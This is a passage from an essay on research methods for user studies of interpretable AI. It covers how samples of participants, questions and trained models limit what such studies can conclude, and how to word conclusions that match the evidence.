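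This null result covers only the preregistered comparison, which changes both the model's transparency and its number of features. In the first experiment, people's estimates were about $12,000 further from the model's when the model was clear than when it was a black box (p = 0.016), and about $8,000 closer when it used two features rather than eight (p = 0.14). These effects mostly cancel, leaving the small difference of $4,000. In the third experiment, people followed clear models more closely than black boxes, measured by both distance (p = 0.041) and weight of advice (p = 0.001). Participants in that experiment made their own estimates before they saw the model, which may explain the reversal. So it would be wrong to conclude that transparency has no effect on how closely people follow a model.

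The fourth experiment shows that a non-significant result can be uninformative even in a large study. Its 800 participants saw two apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, that the model greatly overpriced. People who saw a clear model corrected these prices less than people who saw a black box ($d$ of about 0.37 for one apartment and 0.35 for the other). When a message pointed out the unusual layout, neither difference was significant, and the researchers concluded that the effect had disappeared.

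With the message, the effect for the first apartment was 0.00, with an interval of −0.20 to +0.20. This interval excludes the effect found without the message, and the difference between the two effects is significant (p = 0.01). For the second apartment, which was even more unusual, the effect with the message was 0.16, with an interval of −0.03 to +0.36. The message may have removed the effect there or left it unchanged, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.18).

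## From these participants and models to people and model types

In the fourth experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, testing more participants could have settled whether the warning message worked for the second apartment, but not whether it would work for a third apartment.

The claim that decision trees are easier to understand than neural networks extends beyond the people, questions and models in any one study, so supporting it requires an adequate sample of each. A study with 1,000 participants, eight questions and one model of each type has a large sample of people, a small sample of questions and almost no sample of models.

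### Items as a sample

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about words in 1973. Suppose researchers want to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and test 25 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If they average each person's times and run a paired t-test, the test accounts for variation between people but treats the words as fixed. A significant result shows that other people would probably also read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs. It doesn't show that people read nouns faster in general, because these nouns may happen to be shorter or more familiar. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

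Clark's remedy combined two tests. $F_1$ comes from participants' averages and $F_2$ from items' averages. With two conditions, each is the square of a t-statistic. The combined statistic is

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

If $F_1$ is 6 and $F_2$ is 5, both are significant in a study of this size, but min F′ is 2.7, which is not. The difference is then reliable when either the people or the words are new, but not when both are.

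Forster and Dickinson simulated these tests in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, but min F′ was very conservative when items varied little or people reacted alike. Mixed-effects models avoid much of this problem by estimating both kinds of variation from the data.

A small set of items also limits power, no matter how many people take part. Judd and colleagues plotted this limit for studies in which each condition has its own items. The same three researchers had published the result in 2014. The table shows the highest possible power, calculated with their formula, when the true difference is half a standard deviation.

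| Share of total variance due to items | 8 items in total | 32 items in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 47% | 99% |
| 30% | 20% | 70% |

A study with eight variable items would fail to detect this difference four times out of five, even with a million participants. Judd and colleagues mention one field of research in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items.

If the two samples vary about equally, adding to the smaller one usually increases power more. People can rarely answer hundreds of questions about a model, but different people can answer different questions. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 participants who each give 15 responses. The study has 15 items if everyone sees the same ones and 450 if everyone sees different ones. A compromise is to split the participants into three groups of ten, each with its own 15 items, for a total of 45.

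Researchers can also raise power by choosing very similar items, as they can by recruiting very similar people. Judd and colleagues point out that this narrows the conclusion. A study that uses only loan applicants with round incomes and no missing data will give more precise results, but only for applicants like these.

### When the items are the whole set

Sometimes there are no other items to generalise to. A tree with three yes-or-no questions on every path has eight paths, and a quiz can include one applicant for each. If applicants who follow the same path are equally easy to classify, those eight represent all possible applicants. Treating the eight paths as a random sample from a larger set would then overstate the uncertainty.

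Researchers also rarely choose items at random. They may pick items to represent particular cases, or match them across conditions. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, object to Clark's critique on these grounds. They discuss how matching and counterbalancing can control differences between items, and see no need for separate participant and item analyses.

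This objection is partly right. Matching the questions, or using the same ones for both models, cancels out their general difficulty, but the questions still vary in how much they favour the tree or the linear model.

Even when researchers deliberately pick eight questions because they seem typical, they still want to draw conclusions about the questions they left out. Participants are seldom a random sample either, yet researchers don't conclude that a study of 40 volunteers applies only to those 40. A result that disappears with new questions was probably specific to the original ones. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new, comparable items as well as new people, and often more items than the original study used.

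### One tree and one network

Models within a type vary too. Judd and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on therapy, where patients receive either a new or a standard treatment from different therapists. If each treatment had only one therapist, nobody could tell a better treatment from a better therapist. Likewise, a study with one tree and one network can't separate the effect of the model type from the effect of the particular model.

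In an invented example, researchers train a decision tree and a small neural network on each of five data sets. So many people answer questions about each model that the estimate of their average response time is almost exact.

| Data set | Tree (seconds) | Network (seconds) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 28 | 36 | 8 |
| C | 35 | 41 | 6 |
| D | 44 | 63 | 19 |
| E | 55 | 65 | 10 |
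| Mean | 36.4 | 49.0 | 12.6 |

The trees for data sets A and E differ by 35 seconds, far more than any tree differs from the network trained on the same data. A team that tested only the two models for data set A would find the tree 20 seconds faster, while a team that compared tree E with network B would find the tree 19 seconds slower. Both results could have tiny p-values and be correct for the models tested.

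To draw a conclusion about model types, the researchers have to treat each trained model as one observation. If they ignore the data sets and compare five trees with five networks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 33 seconds (p = 0.19). If they compare the two models within each data set, it runs from about 5 to 21 seconds (p = 0.012). Pairing helps because it removes variation between data sets, just as pairing by participant removes variation between participants.

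If the average times of models of the same type have a standard deviation of $\omega$, and a study uses $k$ models of each type, the variation between models adds $2\omega^2/k$ to the variance of the difference. In this example, $\omega$ is about 14 seconds, so with one model of each type, the standard error for a claim about types is at least about 20 seconds. The researchers couldn't discover this from their own data, because they couldn't measure how much trees vary with only one tree.

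Size and display also complicate comparisons between trees and networks. The two have no common unit of size, so researchers could match them by number of inputs, number of adjustable values, or how well they predict, and each choice gives a different comparison. If researchers draw the tree as a diagram but write the network as a formula, part of the difference in results may come from the display. They could measure the effect of display by showing the same tree as a diagram to some people and as written rules to others.

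Studies with several models of the same kind are probably uncommon. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies with users. In 72, people evaluated a system built on a single AI model, and only three explicitly compared the performance and explainability of different models. One model is enough if the question is whether doctors can use that system, and a bank choosing between two finished models needs only those two. Testing so few models becomes a problem when researchers present the result as a fact about trees or networks in general.

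Adding models is often easier than adding people. Once researchers have written software to train a small decision tree, draw it and generate questions with answers, a second tree takes little extra work. Instead of asking 50 people about one tree, they could ask five people about each of ten trees. They would measure each tree less precisely but learn much more about trees in general.

### Fifty people and one decision tree

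The conclusion of the *ReShap* study extends far beyond all three of its samples. Qian and colleagues trained game-playing AI systems, imitated them with simpler models, and reported that the result preserved "human comprehensibility and trust". Their evidence from people came from 50 participants, who each answered four questions about one tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man.

The sample of people is reasonable for a first study, and the researchers recorded participants' education and experience with this kind of AI. The four questions are a much weaker basis for generalizing. If true accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a 95% interval for accuracy on similar new questions would extend about 25 points either side of the average, compared with about 6 if the only variation were chance in individual answers.

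The researchers compared how well three kinds of simple model (decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression) played, but showed participants only the tree. They chose it partly because it gave the clearest rules, so the study may overestimate how well people would understand a tree chosen at random.

The paper's nine trees, one for each combination of three games and three training methods, differ widely. Two have a single leaf because the AI they imitate always took the same action, and anyone could predict their output immediately. The trees for a moon-landing game use quantities such as speed and angle, while the Ms. Pac-Man trees use 16 numbers with no stated meaning. Accuracy on one tree is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the others.

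The tree that people see may also differ from the tree whose performance the paper reports. Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to at most three questions per path, but measured performance with the full trees. If participants saw the short version, the study tested whether people can follow a simplified tree and whether a larger tree plays well, but not whether people can follow a tree that plays well.

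It is unclear which tree participants saw. According to the appendix, the questions use the printed Ms. Pac-Man tree, but the questions give values such as 15,111.683 for features 2, 4 and 12. The worked example for that tree instead checks features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08. The questions may come from an earlier version of the tree.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people with only one game and one model, and propose comparing several kinds of model in future studies. Their data support a narrower claim about how often 50 people correctly followed one tree on four questions.

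### The case for very small samples

Some psychologists think the demand for large samples is a mistake. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend studies in which a few people each complete a very large number of trials. Each person's data are then precise enough to test the hypothesis on their own. Six participants amount to six replications of the experiment, and researchers check whether the same pattern appears in each.

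Smith and Little point to results that have lasted for over a century. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered how forgetting progresses by testing only himself, and Gustav Fechner did much of his work on perception the same way. Vision science articles still often report two or three observers, frequently members of the laboratory. Smith and Little see no sign that such fields have the most trouble replicating their findings, as they should if small samples were unreliable in themselves. By contrast, about two-thirds of 100 attempts to replicate other psychology studies failed. Smith and Little accept that many old single-person studies were probably wrong and forgotten, so the famous ones show only that the method can work.

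They attribute the success of vision science to three practices:

- **Precise measurement.** Researchers measure quantities such as the faintest contrast a person can detect, where people differ little.
- **Exact theories.** A model predicts a whole curve of performance across many conditions, instead of only that one condition will be faster.
- **Control of variation.** Observers practise until their performance is stable, and researchers often adjust the task so that everyone finds it about equally hard.

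Averages can also hide what individuals do. If each person learns a task suddenly but at a different moment, the group average rises smoothly and suggests gradual learning, even though nobody learned that way. Average response times could mislead in a similar way if half the participants were much faster with a tree and half were much faster with a network. The average difference would be close to zero, and adding participants would make that estimate more precise, but the average would still hide the split.

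Normand (2016), in *Less Is More*, calls psychology's reliance on comparing groups arguably its most fundamental problem. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues instead that underpowered studies add little insight, even when participants are scarce or expensive, because they usually miss true effects and exaggerate the ones they find. The two positions are partly compatible, since a study with thousands of trials per person can have high power for every participant.

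Studies of this kind can show that an effect exists in particular people and describe its form, but they provide less evidence of how common it is. If all seven participants clearly show an effect, and they are a random sample from some population, we can be 95% confident that at least 65% of that population would show it. With three participants, the figure is 37%. Smith and Little agree that questions about how people differ need larger samples.

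Seven people answering eight questions per model, as in one of the 2018 laboratory searches, don't fit this defence. With trial-to-trial noise of 12 seconds, as in the invented 40-second task, one person's difference between two models has a standard error of

$$12 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{8}} = 6 \text{ seconds}$$

If all seven people were truly 5 seconds faster with one model, the chance that all seven averages would show them as faster with that model would be only about one in five. Each person's measurement is too imprecise to serve as a replication. Reducing each person's standard error to 1 second would take 288 questions per model, or over six hours per person for two models.

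Those hours would also change what the study measures. After 288 questions about one tree, people would have memorized it. Vision scientists want practised observers because they study the limits of the visual system, but interpretability researchers usually want to know how well people understand a model they have just seen for the first time. Smith and Little themselves restrict the method to tasks without strong carry-over effects.

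A better fit would be a study in which six people each answer several hundred questions over several days, with a new tree every time. Memorising a tree wouldn't help, and the study would include hundreds of trees. The researchers could predict that each extra level in the tree adds the same number of seconds, and check this separately for each person. The conclusions would still apply only to people with a lot of practice at reading trees.

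Using members of the research team is also riskier in interpretability studies. In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a chatbot that explains language models and tested whether people could predict a model's output after reading its explanations. Six people took part, each working through nine inputs. Four had co-written the paper, and the other two had already used the system in an earlier test. Knowing how a system and its explanations work could easily help someone predict its output, whereas knowing the hypothesis may not help an expert much in seeing a faint pattern.

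Participants predicted correctly in 94.7% of cases after rating a written explanation, and in 85.0% after rating an example of how to change the prediction. The percentages imply that there were only 20 or 40 cases of the second kind, so two to four more correct answers would have closed the gap. People could also read several explanations before they guessed, so a correct guess may count in favour of an explanation that didn't help. Feldhus and colleagues call these results "first evidence", but write in the abstract that "users could more reliably predict the model outcome" with a dialogue than with single explanations. Six people, most of whom had helped design or write about the system, are not enough to support a claim about users.

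### Who takes part, and what researchers conclude

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviews 220 papers with user studies, published between 2012 and July 2022, to examine how often researchers generalize beyond their participants.

| Finding | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Gave no reason for the sample size | 194 of 220 (88%) |
| Drew at least one conclusion beyond the people studied | 150 of 220 (68%) |
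| Did both, as a share of those with broad conclusions | 127 of 150 (85%) |
| Tested lay users without reporting a check of their technical background | 107 of 152 (70%) |

Almost any reason for the sample size counted, including a limited budget or the size of earlier studies, so the 88% isn't the result of a strict standard. Checking people's backgrounds matters because someone with machine learning experience may already know how to read a chart of feature importance. If a sample of supposed lay users includes many such people, the chart will look easier to read than it is for real lay users.

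The 68% figure requires more caution because a paper counted as "unrestricted" if it contained a single broad statement about its results, even if it stated the limits of the study elsewhere. The present tense could be enough to make a statement broad, so "explanations do not improve trust" counted as broad and "explanations did not improve trust" as restricted. Some of these researchers were probably following a habit of academic writing and would readily have agreed that their results might not apply to everyone, but readers who see only the abstract can't know that.

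Peters and Carman also found no evidence that quantitative papers with broad conclusions had larger samples (p = 0.061). This doesn't show that sample size and breadth are unrelated. The estimated correlation was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.34, and the difference became significant (p = 0.027) when they excluded 14 papers that had not been peer reviewed. The broader papers may well have had somewhat larger samples. But size alone doesn't justify a broad conclusion, since 1,000 workers from one crowd platform can be less representative of hospital doctors than 20 doctors are.

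The review draws on three databases, covers mostly studies from 2018 to 2022, and combines very different kinds of research. Two people classified each paper, and two independent raters checked a quarter of the classifications of broad conclusions, with substantial agreement. The exact percentages depend on the definitions, but papers fail to justify their sample sizes too often for the definitions to be the explanation.

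The 2025 healthcare review suggests that small samples are still typical where specialists are needed. Its 82 studies averaged 34.5 participants, but the largest had 262, so a typical study probably had fewer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that 21 (51%) of the quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and that only six of these acknowledged the sample size as a limitation. With two groups of eight, a study has 80% power only for differences of at least about 1.5 standard deviations. With 16 people who each see both conditions, it has the same power to detect a $d_z$ of about 0.75, which is more realistic but still large.

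A small sample of a system's intended users can still be more useful than a large sample of other people. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that only 12 of 41 papers tested systems on the domain experts who were meant to use them. They also compared studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's recommendation over one's own judgement. Of the nine studies that found this bias, five used crowd workers with no stake in the task. All four studies that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work.

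That pattern is a good reason not to apply results from crowd workers to experts, but it doesn't show that expertise prevents automation bias, because the experts also had more realistic tasks and more reason to be careful. A study that gave both groups the same task would help separate these explanations. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend repeating studies with different groups and reporting participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis, along with objective details such as years of experience.

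### Rewriting a claim that is too broad

Peters and Carman suggest two simple changes, using the past tense and naming the people studied. One paper in their review stated, "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations." They rewrite this to begin "Participants preferred". The rewrite is more accurate, but it leaves out who the participants were and what they saw. Another of their rewrites changes only the tense and still refers to "human users".

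A fuller rewrite also names the items and the models. Suppose a paper based on an invented study states:

> Decision trees are easier to understand than linear models.

The researchers could replace it with:

Forty crowd workers without training in machine learning predicted the outputs of one decision tree and one linear model for the same eight loan applicants. On average, they answered 9 seconds faster with the tree (95% interval 2 to 16 seconds) and were similarly accurate with both models. They saw the tree as a diagram with three levels and the linear model as a formula with four inputs.

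The new version replaces "easier to understand" with what the researchers measured and gives readers enough detail to judge whether their own case is similar. It is too long for a title, but "Faster predictions with a small decision tree than with a linear model" would fit and still be accurate.

Peters and Carman also recommend that papers include a statement of where the authors expect their results to hold. In this example, it could read:

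We expect similar results from other crowd workers with these two models and similar applicants. We do not know whether the results would hold for loan officers, for larger trees, or if both models were shown as written rules. A larger tree is the change most likely to reverse the result.

The last sentence is the most useful part, because other researchers can use it to decide what to test next. A general warning that "results may not generalise" would fit any study and doesn't help them decide. The statement also has to agree with the rest of the paper. If the abstract still contains the claim that trees are easier to understand, most readers will remember that claim instead.
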